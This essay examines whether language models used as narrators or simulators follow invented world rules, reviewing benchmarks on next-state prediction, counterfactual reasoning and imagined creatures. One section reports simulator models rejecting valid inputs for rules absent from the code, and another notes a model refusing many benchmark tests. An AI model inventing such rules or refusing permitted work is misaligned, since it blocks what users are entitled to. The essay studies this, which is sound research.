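People judge a rising jar to be impossible, but they can easily picture it. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) investigated whether language models distinguish such events from nonsense. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, chilling it with snow is improbable, and chilling it with fire is impossible. Chilling it with "yesterday" is inconceivable, because the phrase describes nothing that could happen in any world.

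The researchers fed pairs of such sentences into open models of up to 13 billion parameters and recorded the models' internal activity. They averaged the difference in activity between, for example, the probable and the impossible sentences to find a direction, then classified new sentences by their position along it. For models with two billion or more parameters, this worked at least as well as using the probability the model gave to the sentence.

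Estimates based on a model's internal directions can differ greatly from those based on its sentence probabilities. When asked whether someone could clean a cloud, 5% of people said yes. For Gemma-2-9B, the estimate from internal directions was 9%, while the estimate from sentence probabilities was 57%. The models learned to distinguish improbable events from impossible ones last, after the more obvious distinctions.

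A model can represent a rising jar differently from gibberish, so its training doesn't make such a world unintelligible to it. But the model narrates by choosing probable words, and those probabilities may not reflect the distinctions it represents internally.

Lepori and colleagues also tried to use the directions to change what two small models wrote. Without intervention, one model completed "Someone fed the child with a" with a spoon or a bottle of milk. When they pushed it towards the impossible, its suggestions included a song, a video game and a snake. These preliminary results suggest that the directions affect what a model writes. But this technique would not keep a narrator to the valley's rules, because it makes events stranger in general, while the rules require one particular strange event every time. The study also did not test whether the boundary moves when a prompt states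 new physical laws, so that a falling jar becomes the impossible event.

### How well strong models follow explicit rules

There is good evidence that capable models can follow an explicit premise. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), the reasoning model o4-mini was nearly perfect at predicting what a program would do after a stated change. It scored less than half on full counterfactuals, where it first had to infer hidden facts from an observed result. A narrator's usual task is more like the easier one, because it has a description of the world and must work out what happens next. But if Ilse finds a jar on the ceiling and asks how long ago someone let go of it, the narrator has to infer hidden facts too.

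Some of the more pessimistic findings also depend on how researchers present the new information. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two studies. In the early one, which swapped a name in an existing passage, models kept to their stored answer 47% of the time. In the later one, which supplied fluent text supporting the new claim, they followed the context 96% of the time. A designer might therefore do better with a short, coherent account of life in the valley than with a single sentence about gravity.

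Strong models can also follow their context too readily. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a test in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions that called for stored knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the context contained a highly plausible contradiction. A narrator with this tendency might follow the valley's rules well but just as readily accept a villager's mistaken claim about them.

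The effect of a conflict also depends on how many reasoning steps a question requires. *The Table Says Otherwise* (Wang and Liu, 2026) compares two versions of a football database, one accurate and one with altered facts such as players' nationalities and clubs' stadiums. Models were instructed to answer only from the tables. GPT-5.4-Mini made no mistakes with either version when it only had to find one value. When it had to connect several tables, its accuracy fell from 94.94% with the real facts to 84.81% with the altered ones. On questions that also involved comparisons or the order of events, it fell from 77.03% to 58.11%.

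Some of the models' explanations openly used real-world knowledge in place of the altered values. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite did better, dropping from 94.59% to 89.19% on the hardest questions. Both are smaller commercial models, and Wang and Liu did not ask them to reason step by step, so a larger model that does might do better still.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily remove the effect of familiarity, though. When Tighidet and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B, the gap between factual and fictitious questions was 3.10 points at low effort, 4.35 at medium and 4.36 at high. The differences between these gaps were not statistically significant.

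These results suggest that a strong narrator will usually get the jar right, because the event is one step from the rule. Mistakes are more likely with consequences further from the rule. If Ilse lets go of a knife in an open field, it rises into the sky. A day later, the narrator might have a child find it in the grass. This breaks the rule even though nothing falls in the scene, because the knife could only be there if it had fallen.

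### From answering questions to telling a story

Long explanations of invented situations are closer to narration than short answers are. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 what-if questions from sources including a worldbuilding forum and had six models answer them at length. Another model, GPT-5.4, graded how well each answer supported its causal steps and met the question's requirements. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.62 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11. Questions about history and society were generally harder than scientific ones, which is discouraging for research on institutions.

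Among answers scoring below 60, 14.5% of GPT-5.5's and between 30.3% and 38.8% of the other models' drifted away from the premise. These percentages overstate how often drift occurs overall if better answers drift less. Missing or unsupported causal steps were more common, affecting about half of GPT-5.5's weak answers and a larger share of the other models'. A narrator that skips a causal step could report a believable result that doesn't follow from the rules.

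These tests also leave out some of the conditions a narrator works under. A what-if question directs the model to the counterfactual premise. In a simulation, the attempted action may be "Ilse tidies the kitchen", and the narrator has to infer without being prompted that gravity matters. Its answer is then stored in memory, and later calls may rely on it.

The number of decisions matters too. Suppose the narrator reverts in a share *s* of the outcomes that a rule governs, and that its errors are independent. Over *n* such outcomes, the chance of at least one reversion is

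$$
1-(1-s)^n
$$

With a slip rate of 1% and 300 outcomes, the chance of at least one reversion is about 95%, and the researcher should expect three. Real errors won't be independent, because a remembered outcome gives the narrator an example to follow next time, whether the jar ended up on the ceiling or smashed on the floor. Some errors also matter more than others. Three smashed jars may not affect the villagers' institutions, but one report of dry grain in a shed could convince them that granaries work.

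None of the percentages from the question-answering studies can be used as a value for *s*. The 3.37-point gap for Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, is the difference in accuracy between two sets of reading questions, neither of which required a narrator to apply a law of physics. Narration could be harder, because nothing points to the relevant rule, or easier, because the designer can repeat the rule at every step and the memory fills with correct examples.

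Question-answering tests are still useful for choosing a narrator. If a model is given the rule and answers incorrectly about where a released jar goes, the designer can reject it before running a simulation. If it answers correctly, the designer still has to check whether it follows the rule when narrating a scene, such as Ilse tidying the kitchen. Benchmarks in which a model predicts the next state of a simulated world are closer to this narration task.

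## How accurately language models work out what happens next

A narrator takes a situation and an attempted action and works out the situation that follows. Researchers call this task next-state prediction. The state is a record of everything relevant at one moment, such as where each villager is and how much grain each shed holds. If *x<sub>t</sub>* is the state at step *t* and *a<sub>t</sub>* is the attempted action, the narrator does the job of a function

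$$
(\hat{x}_{t+1}, \hat{o}_{t+1}) = f(x_t, a_t)
$$

where *x̂* is the predicted new state and *ô* is the predicted reply, meaning the text that the agent receives.

Scoring a prediction requires a correct answer to compare it with. An executable environment provides one because its code computes what each action does. Researchers give the same action to the code and to a language model, then compare the results, so no one has to judge whether the model's story sounds right. A few lines of code could compute outcomes in the grain valley. If Ilse locks 40 kilograms of grain in a shed overnight, the code would return 20, and any other figure from the model would be wrong.

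Many of these tests count a prediction as correct only if the entire new state matches. A model that gets nineteen values right and one wrong scores no better than one that gets all twenty wrong. A score of 40% means that 40% of the predicted states were entirely correct, and many of the others may have been nearly right.

### Text games and GPT-4

An early measurement came from Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* They modified 31 text games, each built around a scientific or common-sense idea, to record every object and its properties after each step. GPT-4 then predicted the next state for a sample of about 3,000 steps, in most conditions with a written description of the game's rules.

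The tests separated action-driven changes from environment-driven ones. If a player turns on a tap with a cup underneath it, the tap going from "off" to "on" is an action-driven change. The cup filling with water is an environment-driven change, which the world makes by itself once the tap is running. When something had to change, GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 77.1% of the action-driven steps and 49.7% of the environment-driven ones. When it had to predict both together, it reached at most 59.9%. In this combined task, it failed to update some properties that it could update correctly when it only had to predict environment-driven changes.

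In the valley, Ilse locking the door is an action-driven change, and the grain halving overnight is an environment-driven one. A narrator that handles both in one call may describe the locked door but leave the grain at 40 kilograms. Asking separately what changes overnight may help, although this evidence comes from a model now several generations old.

When GPT-4 had to write out the full state, removing the human-written rules lowered its accuracy on action-driven changes only from 77.1% to 70.8%. The games modelled ordinary things such as sinks and bathtubs, so it could often use what it already knew in place of the missing rules. In the valley, the same knowledge would lead it to the wrong answer. A good score in a familiar world may therefore reflect knowledge of that world more than attention to the stated rules.

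Wang and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with four people, all co-authors of the study, who scored 80% on average against GPT-4's 49%. The comparison used the five games where GPT-4 had been worst at action-driven changes, and the researchers chose the steps so that GPT-4 would succeed on about half of them. The result suggests that people can do the task, but the 31-point gap is not an estimate for text games in general.

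### Simulating software from its own code

More recent benchmarks focus on software, because developers want cheap simulated environments for training AI agents. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 tests from 167 small environments, such as systems that manage mutual funds or check log-in codes. In each test, the model sees the complete current state, the requested operation and the program code that carries it out, and must predict the system's reply and every change to the stored data. This setting is unusually favourable for a narrator, because the context contains the exact rule and nothing depends on memory.

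Seven models were tested in their standard modes, without extended reasoning. They predicted the state correctly 99% to 100% of the time when the operation should have left the data unchanged, but only 10.0% to 23.0% of the time when it should have changed something. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 72% for operations that should have made one change and never exceeded 4% for those that should have made five. With extended reasoning, accuracy across all state-changing operations was only slightly better, at 19.0% to 24.7%.

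The number of changes only partly explains how accurate models are. They did better on some large updates that repeated one pattern, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar, and had more trouble when each change needed its own calculation. In the valley, halving the grain in ten sheds repeats one pattern, while a night when Ilse's grain halves, her neighbour's grows and a jar comes loose from its shelf requires several different calculations.

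Some of the failures were also unavoidable, because the code sometimes stored the exact time at which it ran, which a model can't know. Such values occurred in 23% to 28% of the failed predictions with three or more changes, for the six models that Liu and colleagues analysed. A narrator in the valley wouldn't have to predict such values.

A model can also give the correct reply while getting the state wrong. For operations that should have made three changes, four of the models gave exactly the right reply in 72% to 86% of the cases where they got the state wrong. An agent reading those replies would not notice the error. In a narrated world, Ilse could read an accurate account of locking the shed while the recorded amount of grain was wrong, and she would discover the error only when she opened the door.

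### Rules that the simulator invented

One test involved adding three wildlife sightings to a database. The code accepted all three, but four models rejected them for reasons that appeared nowhere in the code. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates recorded within one minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected them for invalid latitudes, including 38.75, which is in fact valid. Two other models accepted the sightings but stored wrong details.

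A narrator that blocks what an agent tries to do can prevent an experiment from happening. If a villager tries to found an open-field grain commons and the narrator replies that the elders forbid it, the researcher may conclude that the villagers never developed the institution.

Liu and colleagues attribute the refusals to the models following real-world conventions instead of the code. Databases do often reject duplicates and impossible coordinates, so the models may have learned to check for them. But both the code and an ordinary database would have accepted these sightings.

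A test about returning borrowed equipment provides better evidence for their explanation. Four models from different developers recorded the same incorrect status for the returned item, a word that suits equipment rental but does not occur in the code. They would be unlikely to agree on a random mistake, so a shared prior is a reasonable explanation. The benchmark did not test this, which could be done by running the same code with the equipment renamed.

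### Reconstructing the state from a long history

*GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) sets a task closer to that of a narrator without grounded variables. The model sees a transcript of earlier actions and replies and has to work out the current state from it before predicting what the next action does. The 1,632 tests cover code, business software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. A program grades answers that clearly match or contradict the correct one, and a language model grades the rest.

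OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best of the 20 models, with 49.57%. Grok 4.6 came second with 28.13%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came third with 26.35% despite refusing 41% of the tests. The ranking is unfair to some of Anthropic's models because their safeguards blocked many requests, which the benchmark counted as failures. Patronus AI, which developed the benchmark, entered its own simulator, which came nineteenth. Across all the models, 631 of the tests went unsolved.

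Accuracy depended strongly on how far an action's effects spread:

| What the action should change | Average success, 20 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.49% |
| Only things it names | About 27% |
| Other things as well | 5.10% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 34.29% in the last group, well above average. This group matters most for the valley, where storing grain affects the household's next meal, its trade with neighbours and perhaps its view of sheds. The 5.10% is not a good estimate of a narrator's accuracy on such effects, because nearly all the tests in that group are long audits that ask for many values at once, and one wrong value fails the whole answer. The decisive event also often happened hundreds of turns earlier. The benchmark shows that these tests are hard but does not isolate the reason.

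A simulator can apply every rule correctly and still fail if it applies them to the wrong number. In one audit, models had to decide whether requests had enough votes, and the votes depended on a number that earlier actions had set or changed 49 times without displaying it. GPT-6 Astra correctly arrived at 89, while Grok 4.6 arrived at 262 and then used all the right formulas on it. Similarly, a narrator that has lost count of the nights could halve Ilse's grain correctly and still report the wrong amount. A researcher who saw only the final figure might think the narrator had ignored the halving rule.

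### A model trained to be an environment

Most of these models were not designed as simulators. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained two models specifically as simulators, using more than ten million records of agents interacting with seven kinds of environment, including command-line terminals, websites and Android phones. In the team's own benchmark, a judge model compares each prediction with the real environment's reply and rates it for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality.

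The larger model averaged 58.71 out of 100, compared with 54.74 for the model it was built from and 58.25 for GPT-5.4. Training helped the smaller model more, raising its average from 47.73 to 56.39. These are average ratings, so they can't be compared with the share of flawless answers on another test. On the benchmark by Saban and colleagues, the smaller model passed 14.46% of the tests and ranked fifteenth. They did not test the model it was built from, so it is unclear how much the specialised training helped there.

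### Games with exact rules and disguised names

Software simulations mostly follow ordinary business logic. Formal games allow a cleaner test, because the rules can be anything and a program can apply them exactly. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tested four models on 35 games written in a logical language. It also disguised the games by replacing meaningful names such as "capture" with numbered terms, random strings, or unrelated dictionary words such as "chair", while keeping the rules the same.

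The table gives the share of predicted states that were completely correct. The models received the current state when predicting a single move, but for five moves they started from the beginning of the game and had to keep track of the state themselves.

| Model | One move | Five moves | Five moves, numbered terms | Five moves, random strings | Five moves, dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
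| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6% | 73.4% | 58.3% | 64.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6% | 59.1% | 42.7% | 41.1% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.6% | 38.9% | 8.3% | 7.9% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 13.3% | 1.0% | 5.9% | 0.1% |

Three of the four models usually predicted the result of a single move correctly, even in games with complicated rules. Accuracy fell as the number of moves grew, and the disguise made longer sequences even harder. Numbered terms lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8.9 percentage points after one move and by 18.1 after ten. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well keep track over more moves.

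Świechowski and colleagues describe the overall effect of disguise as mild. Gemini 2.5 Pro even scored slightly higher with random strings than with the original names when partly correct states earned partial credit, but GPT-OSS 120B fell from 38.9% to less than 10% in every disguise. The stronger models could evidently apply rules to meaningless symbols, but all four models benefited from names that suggested what the rules would do.

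Every model gave its fewest flawless answers when the games used dictionary words. The researchers suggest that a word's ordinary meaning interferes when it conflicts with the game's rules. The valley has a similar conflict, because "shed" and "store" suggest protection but the opposite is true under its rules. Giving the shed an invented name might improve the narration. But disguising the words also removed helpful cues in these games, so a designer would have to try both versions.

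### When an error is a reversion

The game *farmers* gives a clear case of reversion. In the logical language, a fact stays true only if a rule carries it forward to the next step. The designer of *farmers* had apparently forgotten two such rules, so a player who bought or grew one commodity lost any others. The two Gemini models let the player keep the goods, as they would on a real farm or in a normal trading game. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the description contained mistakes, it identified the missing rules, which it had filled in during the simulation without saying so.

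This error counts as reversion, rather than general inaccuracy, because it went toward what would happen in the real world. In the valley, having a jar smash on the floor is a reversion, while having it hover at waist height is a different kind of mistake.

The difference affects what agents can learn. A narrator that gets 90 jars in 100 right and smashes the other ten would have a slip rate of 10%. One that gets 80 right and leaves the other 20 in assorted odd places would be less accurate, but its slip rate would be zero. The ten smashed jars all support the false belief that objects sometimes fall as they do on Earth, whereas the 20 odd results suggest only that the world is unpredictable.

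To measure reversion, a researcher has to choose situations in which the stated rule and the familiar rule give different results, and write down both results in advance. The researcher can then label each narrated outcome as correct, familiar or neither. Tighidet and colleagues similarly counted how many wrong answers to reading questions matched the original article.

The choice of situation matters because models often fail by changing nothing. Wang and colleagues found many properties that GPT-4 should have updated but didn't, and Liu and colleagues report that many models predicted no changes for some complex operations. In the valley, a narrator that leaves Ilse's 40 kilograms of stored grain at 40 may be following the familiar rule that sheds protect grain, or may have failed to update the number. The jar avoids this ambiguity because a narrator that doesn't update its position leaves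 it in mid-air, where neither rule would put it.

By this standard, most of the benchmarks can't say how often reversion occurs:

| Study | Can it separate reversion from other errors? |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | No. The games are based on ordinary science and common sense, so the familiar outcome is usually the correct one. |
| Liu and colleagues | Only as a plausible reading of single cases, such as the shared wrong status for returned equipment. |
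| Saban and colleagues | No. They sort errors by form, such as a wrong value or a missing field. |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | No. The ratings measure closeness to real environments. |
| Świechowski and colleagues | Partly. *Farmers* shows the direction of an error, and the disguised games show how much models rely on names. |

The scores still help researchers judge how much a narrator can handle in one call. A model that loses track of five simultaneous changes will make mistakes in any world, including the valley. But the narrator with the highest score may not have the lowest slip rate.

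### Whether realistic training makes reversion worse

Training a simulator on real environments may strengthen its tendency to simulate every environment as if it worked like them. This is an inference from how *Qwen-AgentWorld* was trained, not an experimental result. Its training examples teach the model to predict what real systems did, and in the final stage a judge model also rewards realism, including plausible values and patterns that match the real environment. A narrator trained this way might be more likely to let the jar fall.

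The effect may extend beyond the environments used in training. When the Qwen Team ran this final stage on terminal data alone, ratings rose by 5.0 to 11.8 points in three other kinds of environment. The team interprets this as a sign that the model learned how environments respond to actions in general. Such knowledge is useful for simulating ordinary software, and if it carries over to other software, it may also carry over to invented worlds.

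There is also reason to expect the opposite, because the Qwen Team trained its models to follow instructions about the simulated environment. Such practice could make a model more attentive to a designer's description. One example describes a computer with only 2 gigabytes of free disk space and requires an installation to fail when the disk fills up. However, this example changes the computer's circumstances but not its rules, since a full disk would also stop a real installation.

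The same is true of the team's fictional worlds. In one of them, 430 people have moved to Mars by 2030, and the model writes consistent news articles and population records about them. The team checked that invented facts in the fictional search environments it used for training followed real-world patterns, such as believable price ranges. Agents trained there became better at real searches, with the smaller model's score on one search benchmark rising from 34.02 to 50.31. This shows that the worlds were useful for training, but not whether the simulator would keep to a rule that contradicts ordinary experience.

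Training models to use the rules in the prompt might reduce reversion. Liu and colleagues trained a small model on examples that included the code for each operation, so the correct answer depended on a rule in the prompt. In environments it had not seen, the model predicted 45.3% of states correctly, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven larger models in their standard modes. If the training examples came from many worlds with conflicting rules, a model could succeed only by reading the rules it was given. That this would reduce reversion is also an inference, because the study found an improvement in overall accuracy and its environments were mostly conventional.

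A researcher could test both ideas by giving a model and its specially trained version the same scenes, set once in an ordinary kitchen and once in Ilse's kitchen. If realistic training strengthens a model's tendency to predict familiar dynamics, the trained version should make fewer mistakes in the ordinary kitchen but predict more often that jars will smash in the valley.

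## How the narrator fills in what the rules leave open

The grain valley's two rules don't specify most of daily life, including whether birds come to eat the grain. The narrator still has to write the morning scene, and if it leaves birds out, Ilse will reasonably conclude that none came.

### What readers assume about a story

Readers of novels also have to fill in what the text leaves open. In *Fiction, Non-Factuals, and the Principle of Minimal Departure*, the literary theorist Marie-Laure Ryan (1980) named the rule they seem to follow, which is to imagine the fictional world as close to the real one as the text allows. In an example from the reference entry *Possible Worlds*, readers who encounter a winged horse picture an ordinary horse with wings. Flaubert never mentions how many legs Charles Bovary has, but readers assume he has two because, as Ryan explains in *Possible Worlds and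 Cognition*, Flaubert would have mentioned a missing leg.

The philosopher David Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, offered a definition of what is true in a story that works the same way. Let *W<sub>f</sub>* be the set of possible worlds in which someone tells the story *f* as known fact, and let *d(w)* be how much a world *w* differs, on balance, from ours. A statement *φ* is true in the story if

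$$
\exists\, w \in W_f \text{ with } \varphi \text{ true, such that } d(w) < d(w') \text{ for every } w' \in W_f \text{ with } \varphi \text{ false}
$$

Some world that fits the story and where *φ* is true is closer to ours than any world that fits the story and where *φ* is false.

In the valley example, the story is the description of the valley, and *φ* is "birds eat grain left in the open". Birds do this in our world, and neither rule mentions them. A valley without grain-eating birds would differ from our world in one more way than a valley with them, so by Lewis's definition the valley has them. A narrator that adds them is reading the description as a competent reader would.

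Lewis's second version measures closeness to the beliefs of the story's original community instead of to the actual world. Under this version, the world of *Little Red Riding Hood* has no computers. A language model's background is its training text, which mixes the beliefs of many communities with their stories, so it has no single community of origin.

Readers also use other stories to fill gaps in a story. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, imagines a tale about a dragon called Scrulch and argues that Scrulch breathes fire even if the tale gives little sign of it, because readers combine the tale with others about dragons. Ryan makes a similar point using *Don Quixote*. Don Quixote won't pay for his night at an inn because he has never read of a knight carrying money. The innkeeper replies that the romances leave money out only because the need for it is obvious. Ryan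 agrees that a world with inns normally has paying guests, but she doubts that the world of chivalric romance has inns at all. Similarly, a narrator might fill the valley's gaps from farming manuals or from folk tales, and the results could be quite different.

People fill gaps in a story without deciding to. Friend's *The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds* describes an experiment in which people read about Tom, who steals from the shop where his friend works and later learns that the friend lost his job over it. The story doesn't mention how Tom feels, but people read a following sentence faster when it referred to his guilt than when it referred to his pride. In another test, they only had to pronounce a printed word, and they were slower when it did not match the emotion the story implied. They had apparently inferred the guilt while reading. Language models learn from text that people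 wrote for such readers, so they may have a similar habit, although these experiments tested only people.

Minimal departure leaves some matters open. Ryan notes that a world where Emma Bovary has blue eyes is as close to ours as one where she has brown eyes, so a reader may imagine either. Nothing in the novel depends on her eye color. In the valley, birds that eat a twentieth of the grain and birds that eat more than half may both seem normal, but Ilse's best decision could depend on how much they eat.

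### When the default decides the experiment

An author cannot state every ordinary fact about a fictional world, such as that characters have blood and that doors open. Ryan also considers the opposite rule, that readers should expect a strange world to differ from ours as much as possible, and rejects it because it gives the imagination nothing to work with. For example, it is unclear what would differ most from an insect. Telling a narrator to assume nothing familiar is therefore not a practical remedy, because without some default it could not write a sentence about the valley.

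There is also a scientific argument for the default. Minimal departure seems to work like a controlled experiment, changing one thing and keeping everything else the same. This is right for some questions. For example, a researcher who wants to know how ordinary farmers would cope with grain that rots under roofs should keep the birds, the rats and the thieves.

The valley, however, is meant to distinguish adaptation from copying, and people built granaries partly because of birds, damp and thieves. A narrator that restores ordinary farm life also restores these reasons for building them. Ordinary farm life includes reasons not to build granaries too, such as rats and fire, but farmers stored their grain despite these. The narrator's additions are therefore likely to favour granaries, and running the simulation more often won't remove this bias.

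Friend distinguishes two ways to depart minimally from the real world. Under the Reality Principle, readers accept the facts of the story and ask what else would then be true. Under her own Reality Assumption, they start with everything that is true of the real world and drop only what the work excludes. She prefers the second partly because large changes have consequences that no one can trace. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, for example, the Earth is a computer built by mice, yet readers still explain the hero's behaviour with everyday psychology.

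The two approaches lead to very different valleys. If grain on open ground grows by a tenth every night, with no limit, then after 30 nights Ilse's 40 kilograms have become

$$
40 \times 1.1^{30} \approx 698 \text{ kilograms}
$$

and after 60 nights she has about 12 tonnes. A narrator that follows the rule to its consequences will describe a valley where nobody is hungry and nobody needs to store, steal or guard anything. A narrator that begins with an ordinary village and changes only what the rules mention will probably describe thin children and a hard winter. Scarcity is then a detail that the narrator has added, and most of the institutions a researcher might hope to see are responses to scarcity.

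Fiction gives a model little practice at following such consequences. One objection to minimal departure, made in a post from Oxford University Press, is that many genres depend on readers not asking what else would be true. For example, Agatha Christie's readers enjoy Miss Marple more if they don't dwell on how many of her acquaintances get murdered. A narrator that also doesn't ask what else would be true could have the grain grow every night and still have the villagers starve.

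### Alien animals that people imagine

People borrow from the familiar when they invent something. In an experiment reported in 1994, the psychologist Thomas Ward asked people to imagine an animal from another planet. According to *Cultural Variations in Evaluation of Creative Work*, which adapts his task, most of the animals had the left-right symmetry, sense organs and limbs of animals on Earth. Ward called the effect structured imagination and found it among professional science-fiction writers as well as students.

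Telling people not to borrow from examples is only partly effective. Ward, Patterson and colleagues review experiments in which engineers designed spill-proof cups and students invented toys and extraterrestrial animals. The participants saw examples and were told not to copy them, but the examples still influenced their work. If language models behave similarly, a designer who lists familiar details for the narrator to avoid may bring some of them into the story.

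The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. In *Imagining the Alien*, an essay on the history of ideas about aliens, Djorgovski (2025) argues that nearly all imagined aliens are projections of life on Earth and of human culture. The astronomer Percival Lowell thought he saw a network of lines on Mars and took them for irrigation canals. The lines were an optical illusion, and his explanation for them came from human agriculture.

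### AlienBench

Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026), in *AlienBench*, gave Ward's task to ten language models. Each model described 30 creatures in response to each of six prompts, which makes 1,800 descriptions. Three other models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) then judged every description on ten features:

- symmetry, body plan and skin;
- sense organs, movement and communication;
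- reproduction, metabolism, habitat and the organisation of the nervous system.

A feature scores one point if it differs in kind from what is typical on Earth. Rolling scores a point, but having six legs doesn't, because the creature still walks. A feature the description leaves out scores nothing. The total runs from 0 to 10, and the researchers averaged the three judges' totals.

The table gives the lowest and highest model scores for each prompt, along with the mean of the ten models' published scores.

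| What the prompt asked for | Mean | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A creature on an alien planet | 4.1 | 2.16 | 6.88 |
| The same, in full biological detail | 5.1 | 2.16 | 7.27 |
| A creature as different from Earth's as possible | 9.3 | 8.68 | 9.87 |
| A creature on a planet with no light | 4.0 | 2.37 | 7.11 |
| A creature on a planet with ten times Earth's gravity | 2.2 | 0.34 | 4.18 |
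| A creature on a planet with oceans of ammonia | 5.2 | 3.67 | 5.94 |

One hundred people recruited online answered the first prompt and averaged 1.93, below every model. Their low average fits Ward's finding about people, but the gap is weak evidence that models are more inventive. Half of the participants finished within about eleven minutes, and Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen point out that paid online workers have a reason to be quick. Shorter descriptions omit more features, and each omitted feature counts as Earth-typical.

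Length affects the comparison between models too. The top scorer, Ministral 3 14B, wrote about twice as much as Grok 4.7, which came second and had far more unusual features for its length. When the prompt asked for full detail, the mean score rose by a point. But length doesn't fully explain the scores, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote at great length and finished near the middle.

GPT-6 Luna scored 8.82 on the third prompt, when asked for the greatest possible difference, and 0.34 on the fifth, when told about the gravity. It can evidently describe creatures unlike Earth's, but it defaults to Earth-like ones in its answers to other prompts.

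Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen do not explain the drop. Perhaps a model given an unusual physical law reverts to familiar biology, but there are at least three other possible reasons. High gravity may justify some familiar features, since a squat animal on thick legs is a sensible answer. The scoring also ignores differences of degree, so a model could thicken the legs, flatten the body and strengthen the bones because of the gravity and receive no points. Finally, a description that concentrates on weight and bones may never mention reproduction or communication, which then score zero.

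The other physical prompts support the idea that the score depends on what the prompt brings to mind. Scores rose with an ocean of ammonia, which suggests unfamiliar chemistry. A planet without light produced the same total score as the plain prompt, though one might expect darkness to change at least the sense organs. The gravity prompt lowered scores for nine models but raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 3.20 to 4.18, so it did not make familiar bodies inevitable. The researchers have released all the descriptions, so anyone could check which features changed and which ones the models left out.

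Small changes in wording had large effects. In one version of the plain prompt, the researchers replaced "a creature" on "an alien planet" with "an organism" on "a planet other than Earth". They chose the new wording to avoid any explicit request for strangeness, but all ten models scored higher, and their mean rose from 4.1 to 6.5. Perhaps "creature" suggests an animal, while "organism" also covers fungi and microbes. Similarly, a designer who calls Ilse's building a "granary" suggests its purpose, while "roofed hut" leaves more open.

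Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen acknowledge that the models were probably trained on descriptions of Ward's task and decades of science fiction, and that a high score doesn't show whether an alien is new or remembered. They print two example descriptions, one by GPT-6 Astra and one by Ministral. Both creatures glow and live in permanent twilight on a planet that always keeps the same side towards its sun. Two examples prove little, but the similarity is what one would expect if both models were drawing on the same stock of stories, as Lewis's readers do with dragons.

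Ministral's creature also shows that being strange is different from obeying a rule. It scored 6.00, against 2.67 for Astra's six-legged grazing animal. It crawls upside down in parts of a cavern that have no gravity, but the same description later calls its lifespan long "for a creature on a high-gravity planet". The scoring rewards unusual features without checking whether they are consistent. In the valley, a narrator could describe singing grain and transparent sheds and still leave Ilse's harvest intact at dawn. Asking the narrator to make the world stranger would add details that the designer has not chosen, without making the narrator more likely to halve the grain.

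### Birds, thieves and owners

Whether an added detail matters depends on whether it changes what the villagers ought to do. The colour of the shed door does not. For pests, the point at which it matters can be calculated. Suppose that birds take a share *b* of any grain left outside each night and that the shed keeps them out. Ilse's 40 kilograms become

$$
40 \times 1.1 \times (1-b) = 44(1-b)
$$

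in the field and 20 in the shed. The field is better as long as *b* is below 24/44, or about 55%.

| Share the birds take | Grain left in the field | Grain left in the shed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 kg | 20 kg |
| 5% | 41.8 kg | 20 kg |
| 30% | 30.8 kg | 20 kg |
| 60% | 17.6 kg | 20 kg |

In the last row, the granary is the right choice, and an agent that builds one has adapted to its world. In the third row, the field is still much better than the shed, but Ilse sees birds on her grain and less of it every morning. If she has never tried the shed, she may well decide that a roof would help. Grain in the field increases only when the birds take less than about 9%. If the narrator writes "the birds had been at it again", it gives no figure, and a later call to the model may turn the phrase into any of these rows.

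Theft works in a similar way, except that a thief may take everything at once. If this happens on 30% of nights, Ilse will still have 30.8 kilograms on average in the morning, compared with 20 in the shed. But because she might lose all of it, a cautious villager might reasonably accept the certain loss in the shed. The narrator must also have assumed that locks work and that grain is worth stealing. The second assumption is odd in a place where a handful left on the ground multiplies seventeenfold in a month, and it makes sense only if the narrator has also assumed that grain is scarce, as it is in the real world.

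The narrator's assumptions about ownership are harder to notice because they may never appear as an event. The rules do not settle whether grain in a field belongs to the person who harvested it, to whoever holds the land, or to anyone who picks it up. If the narrator treats grain left outside as free to take, Ilse's only secure property is what she keeps indoors. She may then choose to lose half her harvest each night to keep the rest. This would look like a copied human habit, although she is responding to a property rule that the designer never wrote. How her neighbours react to that choice depends on the narrator's separate assumptions about society.

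These details can also vary from run to run, because the narrator's text is sampled at random. Birds may appear on the first night in one run and never in another. The villagers then face different conditions even though the designer wrote only one description, and if only one village builds granaries, the birds may be the reason.

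## How familiar social rules enter through the narrator

Promises, threats and titles depend on how people react, whereas birds eat grain whatever the villagers think. A promise binds Ilse only if other people expect her to keep it and react when she doesn't. A threat works only if its target gives in, and a title carries authority only if people defer to whoever holds it. In a game-master simulation, the narrator often writes these reactions, and so decides the outcomes.

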